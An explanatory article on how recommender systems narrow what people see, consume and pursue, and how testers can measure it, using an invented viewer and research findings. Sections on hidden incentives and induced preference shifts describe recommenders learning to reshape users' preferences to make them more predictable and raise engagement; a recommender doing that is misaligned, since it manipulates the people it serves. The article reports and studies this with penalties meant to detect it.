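# How recommender systems narrow what people see and pursue, and how to measure it

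## What recommender systems do and what narrowing means

A recommender system is software that ranks or selects items for a person, usually by predicting from past behaviour what the person will choose. Recommender systems produce the home page of a video site, the feed of a social network, a music service's playlists and the row of suggested products in an online shop. Elaine Rich wrote the first, a program called Grundy, in 1979. It asked readers a few questions, sorted them into stereotypes and suggested books to match. Later systems mostly use what people click, watch and buy instead of asking questions. In *Recommendations and User Agency*, Dean, Rich and Recht (2019) cite a figure of over 70% for the share of YouTube views that come from recommended videos.

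Recommender systems select content based on a person's past behavior, which may narrow what that person sees and, over time, the goals they pursue. Testing this requires knowing roughly how the systems work and specifying what may have narrowed.

### From a record of watches to a ranked list

A recommender starts with a set of users, a set of items, and a record of what the users did with the items. The record can be laid out as a table with a row for every user and a column for every item. Dean and colleagues treat the entry for user *u* and item *i* as a rating, which can be explicit (stars for a film) or implicit (how often somebody played a song). Nearly all of the table is empty because each user has tried only a small fraction of the items, so the software predicts the missing ratings.

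Matrix factorisation, one classical way to do this, gives every user and item a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, the program multiplies the user's list by the item's list, entry by entry, and adds up the results. Suppose a viewer has the numbers (0.9, 0.2), a football clip has (0.8, 0.1) and an accordion lesson has (0.1, 0.9). The clip scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 and the lesson 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27, so the clip goes higher on the page. The program adjusts the numbers until its predictions come close to the recorded ratings, without anyone deciding in advance what the numbers stand for. It then lists the unseen items with the highest scores.

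Social networks predict several things at once. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that the formula Twitter published in 2023 estimated the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the products. The company chooses the weights, and different weights would put different posts on top. The platform's current code, in xAI's *X algorithm* release of May 2026, ranks posts with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots.

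Carefully scoring every pair of user and item would take too much computation for any platform. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides the work into four stages. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A fast process that takes little computation then picks promising candidates. On YouTube, this cuts billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*. A slower model then scores the candidates for this user at this moment. Finally, the platform re-ranks the list for other reasons, such as avoiding a run of near-identical items. Platforms have a commercial motive for this last step because, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute points out, less variety may hold people's attention in the short term but spoil the service for them in the long term.

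The model then trains again on what people did with the list. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that picks candidate videos for YouTube, built on Google's Gemini language models. In the paper's scaling experiments, the model received roughly a person's 100 most recent watches and was trained to predict the video they watched next. The model trains on about 250 million examples a day. The engineers favour examples with signs of engagement and satisfaction, so a click with little sign of either counts for less. What people choose therefore helps determine what the system recommends next, a cycle known as a feedback loop.

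### One viewer's week

Dana, an invented viewer, uses a site like YouTube to learn the accordion, follow a council election, and wind down after work with football highlights.

On Monday Dana searches YouTube for a first accordion lesson and watches nearly all of it. The site records the search and how long Dana watched. Beside the video it suggests lesson two and a clip by a well-known player. YouTube says that these suggestions depend mainly on the video now playing, while the home page depends mainly on watch history. So on Tuesday, seven of the twenty videos on Dana's home page are about football, six are about the accordion and the rest are about politics and various other topics. Dana is tired, watches three football highlight reels and scrolls past the accordion lessons.

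YouTube tells creators that its system also takes into account the videos a viewer ignores or dismisses, along with what similar viewers watched. Dana's Wednesday and Thursday are much like Tuesday. On Friday Dana marks a council debate "not interested", having already heard it on the radio, and the site stores the click without the reason. By Sunday, sixteen of the twenty videos on the home page are about football.

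No part of the software has failed, and nobody at the company set out to keep Dana from the accordion.

### Four things that can narrow

A person's *exposure* is what the system shows them. Breadth means how many kinds of content there are and how evenly attention is spread over them, and narrowing is a loss of breadth compared with a stated baseline. Dana's exposure has clearly narrowed compared with Tuesday's home page, but the result might differ with another baseline, such as the page a viewer with no history would get.

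*Consumption* is what the person watches, reads, hears or buys. Suppose Dana kept up the lessons all week by searching for their titles, and followed the election through a channel subscription. Dana's viewing would then be as mixed as the week before, even though the home page was less mixed. Dana's *goals*, meaning what Dana is trying to achieve by using the site, are also the same three as before.

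The fourth thing is what Dana could still get by trying. Dean and colleagues call an item reachable for a user if some permitted change in the user's record, such as a new rating for an old item or a reaction to something now on the list, would cause the system to recommend it. If two evenings of accordion videos would bring the lessons back to the home page, the lessons are reachable, even if Dana never watches those videos. If nothing Dana could do would bring them back, the system has closed them off. If Dana never tries, a log of Dana's viewing would look the same in both cases. The idea extends from items to goals. Someone who has dropped the accordion may still have every means of taking it up again, or may find that the site no longer offers a workable route from beginner to player.

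In that week, exposure narrowed but consumption and goals did not, and reachability is unknown until someone tests it. A study could therefore correctly report narrowing if it measured only the home page, or no narrowing if it measured only viewing.

The breadth of what one person sees is also easily confused with the breadth of what all users see together. He and colleagues counted how many different videos it took to make up 95% of everything their model showed to users. The count was 2.6 times that of YouTube's older model for long videos and 13 times for short ones. Collective diversity rose a lot, but each viewer could still have gotten a narrower page than before, as long as the pages differed more from one another.

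Recommender systems are not always the cause of narrowing, and users do not always object to it. In *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) cite earlier research in which people's consumption narrowed over time even without recommendations. They also interviewed sixteen active users of the film recommender MovieLens. Twelve felt that the system had at some point pigeonholed them, meaning that its suggestions had become too narrow and too similar to what they had already seen. Ten expressed an attitude to this, and six of those were neutral, saying that narrow and broad suggestions can each be useful depending on the occasion. The interviewees were volunteers who had logged in more than a dozen times in a year, so the sample was unlikely to include people who had left because of pigeonholing.

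### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

The worry that personalisation narrows what people see predates recommender systems. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) traces it to at least the 1950s and counts Philip K. Dick's fictional "homeostatic newspaper" among its precursors. The best-known early example is the Daily Me, a newspaper that a computer would assemble for a single reader's tastes. Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, described it in *Being Digital* (1995) and welcomed the idea. The law professor Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term "echo chamber" for the internet in 2001, asked what such a newspaper would do to a democracy.

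Early on, the people who built recommenders complained that the items on a list were too similar to be useful. For example, a reader who bought one detective novel might be recommended ten more by the same author. This complaint had little to do with politics. In 2005 Cai-Nicolas Ziegler and colleagues proposed a measure of how similar the items on a recommended list are to one another, and found that more varied lists could leave users more satisfied. A year later Sean McNee and colleagues included "pigeonholing" in their model of how people and recommenders interact.

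The internet activist Eli Pariser, who coined "filter bubble" around 2010, combined the two worries. *The Filter Bubble* (2011) argues that personalisation creates "a unique universe of information" for each person. In the best-known example, Pariser asked friends to search for "Egypt" during the revolution there. One friend's first page of results prominently featured links about the uprising, and another's did not. The journalist Jacob Weisberg had five associates with different politics run a few searches that same year, and their results barely differed. Both tests involved too few people to settle the question, and both used search engines, where the user supplies the topic.

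Pariser's book also used "filter bubble" to mean several things. Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, find in it a fear that people will indoctrinate themselves with their own ideas, regret over lost chance discoveries, a claim about confirmation bias, and a complaint that sex and gossip crowd out other news. Researchers who wanted to test the idea had to pick one. After coding 40 empirical studies in detail, Albert and colleagues sort them by whether the researchers looked for the bubble in what the system shows, what users do, or what users prefer. The first two are exposure and consumption, and none of the three is reachability. The third is close to goals, but we can know that Dana likes football without knowing what Dana is using the site to achieve.

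Some definitions of "filter bubble" conflict. Stray and colleagues list one that describes a fall over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations, and another that describes a group of people who prefer to talk to each other and shut out outsiders, which could happen without a recommender. It is safest to stay close to Pariser's use of the term, for the state of a person whom personalisation has cut off from other content. This is a strong condition, and Dana's Sunday page, though a case of narrowing, falls well short of it.

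### Echo chambers and polarisation

In an echo chamber, people repeatedly encounter mostly views they already hold. Albert and colleagues distinguish it from a filter bubble by who does the selecting. People build echo chambers by choosing agreeable sources and company, whereas in a filter bubble the system selects what they see. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) instead uses "filter bubble" only to mean that the system serves limited content, and "echo chamber" to mean that repeated exposure strengthens or weakens a user's interest.

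The two accounts can classify the same case differently. If a feed full of football makes Dana keener on football, that is a filter bubble under the first account, because the feed did the selecting, but an echo chamber under the second. Readers therefore have to check which account a study follows. The first account suits questions of responsibility better, while the second is easier to model.

Political polarisation, by contrast, is a condition of a population, in which groups with different politics move further apart in their opinions or come to dislike each other more. Narrowing might contribute to it, but only if the content is political and exposure changes what people think. Stray and colleagues judge that single media items have a small direct effect on opinion on average, though the effect could be large for a few people or build slowly through recurring themes. Strong partisans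 can also have broad media diets. Stray and colleagues quote a finding that people who had been on white supremacist sites were twice as likely to visit the *New York Times* site in a given month as people who had been on Yahoo! News.

Keeping the three apart changes how one reads the sceptical reviews. The literature review *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* concludes that echo chambers are much less widespread than people assume, finds no support for the filter bubble hypothesis, and calls the evidence on polarisation mixed. The review article *Filter bubble* adds that users of search engines and social media seem, if anything, to get a more diverse media diet than non-users. This is good evidence against the idea that the public is sealed off from opposing news, but it has little bearing on hobbies, music or whether someone keeps practising an instrument. Dean and colleagues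 also object that favourable results of this kind come from comparing personalised services with cable news or well-known publishers, which are less and less the alternative people face when algorithms sort nearly everything.

### Why goals need separate attention

Suppose that a month later Dana has stopped searching for lessons. The home page now offers football, cookery, stand-up comedy, train journeys and clips of people restoring old tools, and Dana watches some of each. Dana sees more topics than before, but watches all of them to wind down and no longer uses the site for the accordion or the election.

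People can also watch the same item for different purposes. *Large Language Models for User Interest Journeys* (Christakopoulou, Lalama and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an item on cooking with herbs for mental clarity. One person may watch it to learn Mediterranean cooking, another to improve gut health, and a third to start a herb garden. A label such as "food" would hide these purposes, and someone who watched only herb videos could be pursuing all three.

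Researchers at Google call a series of interactions that serves one lasting interest, need or goal a *journey*. They sent surveys to about 12,000 users of an online platform. About two-thirds of respondents had recently used the platform for a journey they valued, and about eight in ten of them had been watching or reading things related to one for more than a month. Because the questions were about interests that the platform had helped with in a meaningful way, the answers probably make it look better than it is. They still show that many people have purposes that last much longer than one evening's viewing.

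A recommender trained to predict the next video a user will watch has no direct record of that user's goals. Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, argue that clicks and time spent are only weakly correlated with what users care about, and suggest letting people state long-term goals in their own words, such as "become more physically fit". Without such statements, a researcher has to infer goals from behaviour or ask users about them. The feed alone is also a poor source of evidence about goals, because half of Christakopoulou and colleagues' respondents named the search bar as the feature they used most for their journeys, and only 20% relied on the recommendations.

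## How a recommender can narrow what people see and want

Between Tuesday and Sunday, the number of football videos on Dana's home page rose from seven out of twenty to sixteen. The count alone does not explain why. The software may have amplified a slight, steady preference. Watching football may have made Dana like it more. If the company trains its system to keep people on the site for months, the system may have scored better by making Dana easier to please. Or Dana may have kept watching football out of tiredness and habit, and would have done so without any recommendations. These causes produce different patterns in the data, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

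### When tastes stay the same

Suppose a user clicks 60% of the kind A items they see and 50% of the kind B items, and the software fills each new list in proportion to the clicks on the last one. The first list holds 50 of each. The user clicks 30 of A and 25 of B, so A gets 30/55, or 55%, of the second list. Every round multiplies the ratio of A to B by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. After ten rounds the ratio is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 to 1, and A fills 86% of the list. After twenty it is about 38 to 1, and A fills 97%, even though the user's taste hasn't changed.

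A count of clicks mixes what the user likes with what the user saw. If the software divided clicks by showings, it would find the true rates of 60% for A and 50% for the other kind, and dividing the list in proportion to those rates would keep A at 55% permanently. But if it put the items with the highest rate first, A would fill the whole list at once, even without a feedback loop. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) likewise warns that ranking purely by relevance can narrow exposure even when the predictions are accurate. The list can also narrow when the user clicks on both kinds at the same rate. If the software draws a short list at random in proportion to past clicks, chance will eventually remove one kind from it, and the user then can't click on that kind to bring it back.

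A tester can recognise this cause from the clicks per showing. In the example, these rates stay at 60% and 50% throughout, even though A receives about 98% of all clicks by the twentieth round. On a live platform the rates are less reliable, because the few B items that still appear are probably the ones the software predicted would do well. It helps to have data from some items shown at random. *DPR* (2023) compares such data with data from recommended items and finds significantly different trends, which it attributes to the loop. The user's profile can drift too. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) treats the genre mix in a user's profile at the start of a simulation as the user's initial taste, and measures how far the loop shifts the recorded mix from it.

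*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) is the best-known formal account of this narrowing that assumes people's tastes don't change. Algorithmic confounding occurs when a platform models people's behaviour without accounting for how its own recommendations influenced that behaviour. Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users. Ten new items arrived each round, and every user picked one item based on how much they expected to enjoy it and where it appeared on the list. Some simulated platforms trained their software once, after 50 rounds in which users saw only new items. Others retrained it every round from the tenth onwards.

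To measure the effect, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the software rated most similar. They defined overlap as the number of items both had consumed divided by the number either had consumed, and compared it with the overlap under perfect recommendations. When the systems were trained only once, the excess overlap was mild and soon faded. With retraining, it kept growing under every system except one that recommended at random, and users got no matching gain in enjoyment. The users who enjoyed their items least generally had the most excess overlap.

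Chaney and colleagues conclude that careless retraining leads people to consume a narrower range of items, but their measure compares users with one another, so the result concerns collective diversity more than the range any one person consumes. In later simulations that measured individuals directly, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (*The Diversity Paradox revisited*, 2026) retrained eight recommenders monthly on data that began with real shopping and listening records, and each person's consumption grew more uneven over time. Retraining can also help the user. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment, describes how fresh, informative signals let a platform correct a mistaken estimate of someone's tastes and end a poor match that the feedback loop had sustained.

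### When tastes follow exposure

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a 2019 paper from DeepMind, models how a user's interests change in response to recommendations. The user's interest in item a at step t is μₜ(a), which is positive for liking and negative for dislike. After the user sees the item and clicks or doesn't, that interest changes slightly. The paper calls the interests *weakly degenerate* if their distance from the starting point, ‖μₜ − μ₀‖, exceeds every bound at some time, even if it later falls back, and *strongly degenerate* if the distance tends to infinity, so that it eventually stays above any given bound.

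Weak degeneracy requires only that an interest have some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below that level. This is too permissive to be much use to a tester, because even an interest that is always pulled back towards its starting point can meet the condition if noise can occasionally carry it any distance away. Strong degeneracy, which is the version to worry about, also requires that changes in the interest have a maximum size and that, far from the middle, the average change moves it further out.

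In the simplest case, interest in an item follows μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b, where μₜ is the interest at step t and k describes how that interest affects the next change. If k is above zero, interest grows exponentially unless it starts exactly at the balance point, −b/k. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k however often the item appears. The theorems therefore show what follows if liking an item makes people like it more. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer presumably differs between a political cause and a pop song.

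The paper then simulates a user who sees five items at a time from a fixed pool of 100, for 5,000 steps. A click moves the user's interest in an item by a small step, and a showing without a click moves it the opposite way. Interests drifted under all five recommenders, most slowly under the one that chose items at random. Under the other four, both the list and the user's strongest interests quickly shrank to the same five items. Adding a little random noise to the rankings of a recommender with perfect information about the user's interests sped up the drift, because it helped the recommender find the items whose appeal grew fastest. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift.

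Later models include an innate view that limits how far recommendations can move a user's opinion. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), opinions run from −1 to 1. In one case the opinion settles at ηx₀ + (1 − η)u₀, where x₀ is the innate view, η is its weight and u₀ is the position of the recommended content. Someone with an innate view of −1 and η = 0.7 who sees only content at +1 ends up at −0.4. Users in this model can also respond by clicking less. They can return to x₀ by giving up the platform, or keep using it and hold the drift below a limit they choose. People do seem to behave this way, since *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites surveys in which users report choosing strategically what to consume. A skipped video may therefore mean that a viewer likes the subject and is trying not to get drawn in.

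A change of taste need not be a loss. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) describe preferences and behaviour as causing each other, partly through skill, because people tend to prefer what they find easy. Three weeks of lessons might make Dana better at the accordion and therefore fonder of it. Franklin and colleagues would judge such a change partly by the person's *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about what their own preferences should be (Dana may well want to like the accordion more), and partly by whether the person would accept how the change came about.

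When a recommender changes people's taste for a kind of item, they click it more or less often each time it is shown. To test for this, a tester could randomly assign similar users to feeds with different amounts of football for several weeks, then show everyone the same fresh mix. If one group now clicks more of the football in that mix, exposure has changed its taste. Repeating the test after a break would show whether the change lasts. Without the common mix, the tester could not tell whether a group clicked more football because it liked football more or because it was shown more.

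### When the system gains by changing the user

A system scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by changing people so that they are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call the second incentive *present* if changing users would raise the score, and *revealed* if the training method would lead the system to learn to do it. The incentive can be present but hidden for years, typically because training rewards only the next click and ignores how today's recommendations affect the user a month later.

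Krueger and colleagues built very small tests to find out which training methods reveal a program's incentive to make its later predictions easier. In one, a program has to predict two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for both is always zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict in the next round. Programs trained in the ordinary way passed the test by not exploiting this. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many copies at once and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often failed the test, although the measure of success had not changed.

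The same outer loop, applied to a toy news recommender, made users' interests shift faster and further. It also changed the audience more quickly, because readers who disliked the top story became less likely to come back. Narrowing in platform-wide averages may therefore come from some people leaving, without any individual changing. The effect appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, so a test on a weak model could miss it. Shuffling the copies between groups of users had largely removed the problem in the small tests, but it did not work well for the news recommender.

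Training a recommender for long-run reward exposes it, by design, to the incentive to change what users want. Such training usually relies on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a check that a company could run before launching a new system.

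Carroll and colleagues begin with logs of the lists people saw and the items they picked. Preferences don't appear in a log, so the researchers assume that the better an item fits a user's present preferences, the more likely the user is to pick it. They then train a neural network to read a history and estimate the user's next preferences as a set of probabilities. The assumed rule turns this estimate into a forecast of the next pick, and training adjusts the network until its forecasts match the log. To try out a new recommender, the program takes a real history, draws a list from the new system, simulates a pick, adds both to the history and repeats the process from there. Many such runs give a range of preferences the user might end up with. The network has to generalise to histories that no earlier system produced, so the method needs logs from a varied set of recommenders.

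To decide which shifts are a problem, Carroll and colleagues name a few changes they are prepared to trust, called *safe shifts*, and flag whatever departs far from them. This lets them avoid defining a bad shift. One candidate for a safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the "natural" shift, which is how the user's preferences would change under a recommender that picks at random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

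The distance from a safe shift is the sum, over all steps, of xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ, where xₜ describes the item the user picked, uₜ is the user's preferences at that step, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the preferences the user would have had under the safe shift. Suppose a viewer's preferences for football and music have moved from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), and the viewer picks a football clip described by (0.8, 0.1). The clip scores 0.73 under the current preferences and would have scored 0.45 under the earlier ones. The difference of 0.28 is engagement that comes only from the change in preferences.

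Carroll and colleagues train recommenders on a score with three equally weighted parts: ordinary engagement, the value of the same picks under users' initial preferences, and their value under users' natural preferences. The system then scores lower on items that appeal to users only because it helped change their preferences. They compared four recommenders on simulated users, two trained to optimize the next pick and two trained to optimize long-run results.

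| Recommender | Engagement | Same picks, initial preferences | Same picks, natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next pick, no penalty | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Long run, no penalty | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Next pick, penalty | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Long run, penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

Without the penalty, the long-run system got the most engagement, but judged by users' original preferences, its picks had slightly negative value. The penalty fixed this but cut engagement from 7.5 to 5.3. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but it is about 30%, which few companies would readily accept. These figures come from systems trained directly on the simulated users. When the systems had to learn from the estimated model instead, as they would in practice, the penalty still worked, with a sum of 15.5 against 3.4 without it. The model ranked the two systems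 correctly, but it overestimated the unpenalised system's sum at 7.2, more than double the actual figure.

Carroll and colleagues simulated all the users and designed the simulation so that the incentive to shift preferences would have an effect. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle. Everyone started near 130 degrees, but users became more predictable close to two other directions, so a long-run system benefited from pushing them there. The experiment shows that the method can detect manipulation where it exists, but not how common manipulation is on real platforms. The choice of safe shifts is also debatable. A random feed has effects of its own, and a system that helped Dana fall in love with the accordion would be penalised if random videos would not have done so. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalise harmless systems. They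 also concede that their "preferences" explain momentary choices and do not capture what a person wants in the long term, so the method does not measure a narrowing of goals.

Follow-up work has mostly been theoretical. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a general mathematical framework in which the same outcome can be good by a person's earlier preferences and bad by their later ones, and argues that existing ways of aligning AI may reward questionable influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting both the total shift a system may cause and the size of any single step, measured against a baseline policy. Under a penalty, a system can still cause a large shift if the gain in engagement outweighs the penalty. A hard limit prevents this, but someone still has to choose the baseline.

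Companies already train recommenders for long-term engagement. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes how Spotify predicts whether a listener will form a lasting habit with a podcast, without waiting the 60 days needed to observe it, and reports that the approach increased engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) also reports better engagement and retention in live tests. These gains could come from serving people's existing interests better or from reshaping those interests.

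A tester can tell them apart by comparing versions of the same system that differ only in how far ahead they are trained to maximize engagement. The worrying pattern is that the long-run version gets more engagement, but its picks score worse by users' earlier preferences, and its users move towards the same few predictable tastes wherever they started. If tastes shift just as much under the version trained for the next click, the long-run incentive is probably not the cause.

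### When people stay near what they know

A person's choices can also narrow without a recommender. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, model someone who faces 200 items, has time for 20, and cannot know how good an item is before trying it. With each item they try, they also learn about similar ones. Someone who enjoyed one detective series has reason to expect the next to be good, and knows roughly what it will be like.

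A case with four items in a ring shows the mechanism. At first, the user expects every item to be worth 0, with a variance of 1. They try item 0 and find it is worth 0.5. If neighbouring items have a correlation of 0.5, the expected value of item 0's two neighbours rises to 0.25, and that of the item opposite rises to only 0.125. The user is also less uncertain about the neighbours, whose variance falls to 0.75, compared with 0.94 for the item opposite. So the user picks a neighbour. If item 0 is instead worth −0.5, the neighbours have a lower expected value than the item opposite, at −0.25 against −0.125, and a user who doesn't mind risk will pick the item opposite. But a cautious user subtracts ½γ times the variance from each expected value, where γ measures dislike of risk. Once γ exceeds 4/3, this user picks a neighbour of the item they disliked, because they are less uncertain about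 its value.

In the full simulation, users without recommendations chose increasingly similar items, which fits the earlier evidence that people narrow their choices on their own. The effect was stronger for cautious users and when similar items had more similar value. Recommendations reduced this narrowing because they gave users information about kinds of items they had not tried. They also made different users' choices more alike, since everyone received the same information about which items are generally good.

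That conclusion depends on a very helpful recommender. It has exact information about how good each item is for people in general, informs users about the whole range, and does not learn from clicks, so the feedback loop cannot arise. Dana's home page provides information about only the twenty videos on it, and when sixteen are about football, it can do little to make the accordion seem less risky. The model also gives a reason not to treat breadth as good in itself. Among users who had no recommendations and no fear of risk, those with the most varied consumption tended to be worse off, because they kept moving on from things they disliked.

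*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) provides some direct evidence that beliefs affect what people watch. In its experiment on MovieLens, people more often watched films they expected to like and felt sure about. Watching a film appeared to shift their beliefs about similar films, but a recommendation alone did not. These results support the idea that people are drawn to the familiar, and suggest that recommending one film from an unfamiliar genre will not make people more open to the rest of it. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) makes public what users expected of films they had not seen, how certain they were and what the site recommended to them, so other researchers can test the idea.

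Habit can narrow what people consume even if they have no beliefs about quality. In the simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, individual consumption grew more uneven even when users ignored every recommendation, because the rule for their unaided choices drew 40% of the candidates from what they had already consumed most. Self-selection is harder to spot in real data. People who follow recommendations may have narrower tastes to begin with than those who don't, and comparing the two groups would then make it look as if the recommender had caused the difference.

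Narrowing that comes from the user should continue where the recommender has no influence, such as in searches, subscriptions and purchases elsewhere. To separate beliefs from habit, a tester can give people trustworthy information about something unfamiliar and see whether they try it. Turning off personalisation is a less conclusive test than it seems. The platform stops learning from Dana's clicks, but Dana still learns from watching, and that alone may keep narrowing Dana's choices.

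## Choosing what to measure and what to compare it with

A tester who turns off Dana's personalisation has already decided to study one viewer rather than everyone on the site, to compare that viewer's home page with an unpersonalised one, and to run the test for a certain number of weeks. Someone who made different decisions could study the same site and reach the opposite conclusion. Testers should write these decisions down before they compute any numbers, because afterwards it is tempting to choose the comparison that gives the expected answer.

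### One person's breadth or everyone's

Two studies of the same recommender can correctly report opposite changes in diversity if one measures individual diversity and the other measures collective diversity. Suppose four people use a music service, and one listens only to jazz, one to folk, one to metal and one to opera. The service then gets all of them to divide their time equally between jazz and folk. Each person now hears two genres instead of one, so individual diversity has doubled, but the group as a whole hears two genres instead of four, so collective diversity has halved.

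| | Genres per listener | Genres in all | Genres any two listeners share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has their own genre | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| All listen to the same two | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All listen to all four | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Overlap between listeners needs its own column because listeners can end up hearing all the same genres even if the service loses none, as in the bottom row.

If listeners feel pigeonholed, the relevant measure is the number of genres each listener plays. If metal bands are losing their audience, it is the number of genres played across all listeners. People who think a society needs shared topics of conversation care about how much listeners' choices overlap, and they might welcome the move to jazz and folk.

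Researchers have argued about overlap since at least 1996, when Paul Resnick, who worked on early recommenders, asked whether the "global village" would fracture into tribes. *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?* (Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues, 2014) sets out the positions in this fragmentation debate. Sunstein and Pariser expected personalisation to leave people with less in common. Pattie Maes, who created one of the first recommenders, added that people see a film partly to talk about it with others. Greg Linden, who helped build Amazon's recommender, replied that personalisation is meant to help people discover things.

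*Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2008) uses formal models to study how recommenders affect sales. In the simplest model, a shop sells two products, A and B. Without a recommendation, each customer picks A with probability p. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more, and the customer accepts the recommendation with probability r. A's share of sales tends to p(1 − r) + r if A takes a lasting lead, and to p(1 − r) if B does. With p = 0.55 and r = 0.75, A would get 55% of sales without recommendations, but with them it ends up with either 89% or 14%, depending largely on early luck.

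They then simulated shoppers who favoured products close to their own tastes. One recommender suggested what similar shoppers had bought, but gave less weight to products that were already popular. The average number of different products each shopper bought rose from 1.67 to 1.83, but sales still became slightly more concentrated because shoppers were discovering the same new products. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products sell equally and approaches 1 when a few account for nearly all sales, rose from 0.72 to 0.74. A standard recommender, which gave popular products their full weight, reduced both kinds of diversity, with shoppers buying 1.47 different products on average and the Gini coefficient rising to 0.81.

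Barlacchi and colleagues use *diversity paradox* to mean that individual diversity rises while collective diversity falls. In their simulation, individual consumption narrowed over time, but heavier use of recommendations tended to leave people with more varied consumption than lighter use.

Hosanagar and colleagues looked for fragmentation among users of a music recommendation add-on for Apple's iTunes player, and found instead that users' purchases overlapped more after they installed it. The figures here come from an early draft of the study, *Recommender Systems and their Effects on Consumers* (Fleder, Hosanagar and Buja, 2009). Over two months before installation, 23% of pairs of users had bought at least one artist in common. Afterwards 46% had, while the figure stayed at 19% among people who had not yet installed the add-on. Much of the increase came from volume, because users bought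 about 50% more songs, and people who buy more are more likely to have an artist in common. When the researchers randomly sampled the later purchases to match the earlier number, the figure rose only from 23% to 27%. A tester therefore has to decide whether to hold volume constant.

The person who receives the recommendations may also be the wrong person to measure. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system that suggests children's books to teachers in *De-centering the (Traditional) user*. A tester worried about whether the system narrows what children read should count the books that reach each child.

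### Choosing a baseline

In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, whether the standard recommender narrows or broadens sales depends on what it replaces. Sales have a Gini coefficient of 0.81 with the recommender, so they are more concentrated than in a shop with no recommender (0.72) but less concentrated than in a shop that shows everyone the five best sellers (0.85).

Lawmakers who want to regulate "amplification", roughly the extra reach that an algorithm gives to some content, have the same problem. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, consider several baselines and find none obviously natural or impartial. EU DisinfoLab's *Mapping algorithmic amplification* (2025) notes that amplification still has no universal definition. The practical answer is to choose the baseline that fits the question and to state it every time.

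Comparing Dana's home page with last month's shows whether it changed, but not why. The election may be over, or Dana may have a new job. If Dana has used the site for years, the feedback loop had also already shaped last month's page. A comparison group can at least account for outside events. The iTunes study used people who installed the add-on later, whose music libraries recorded what they had bought in the same months without it. But people choose when to install the add-on, and may do so because they have just become keener on music. About half of the users who installed it also removed it before the study ended, and the researchers left them out.

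Comparing what people do with and without recommendations comes closest to measuring the recommender's effect, but it is hard to know what they would use instead. They might search, ask friends or go by a best-seller list, and each could lead them to a different range of items. Shops like Amazon also rarely have records of what customers did before they saw any recommendations.

On networks where people follow accounts, testers often compare the ranked feed with one that shows those accounts' posts newest first. When Twitter switched to a ranked feed in 2016, it kept 1% of users on a time-ordered one, so researchers could later compare the reach of politicians' posts in the two groups. A time-ordered feed is not neutral because, as Stray and colleagues point out, it gives more space to accounts that post often and has no defence against spam. On YouTube or Spotify, a list of every new item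 would be useless.

Past recommendations also influence whom people follow, so comparing a ranked feed with a time-ordered one can understate the ranking's effect. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023) demonstrates this with a simulation of 100 accounts that all draw their interests from the same distribution. The ranking gave some accounts an undeserved boost, and users had a 5% chance of following each account they saw. After 50 rounds, the boosted accounts got no more exposure from the ranking than from a time-ordered feed, because so many users already followed them. If the ranking had been fair until then, the same comparison would have shown the boost giving them up to about four times the exposure. If Dana subscribed to a dozen football channels that the home page had suggested, a time-ordered feed would be full of football too, and the comparison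 would show little narrowing.

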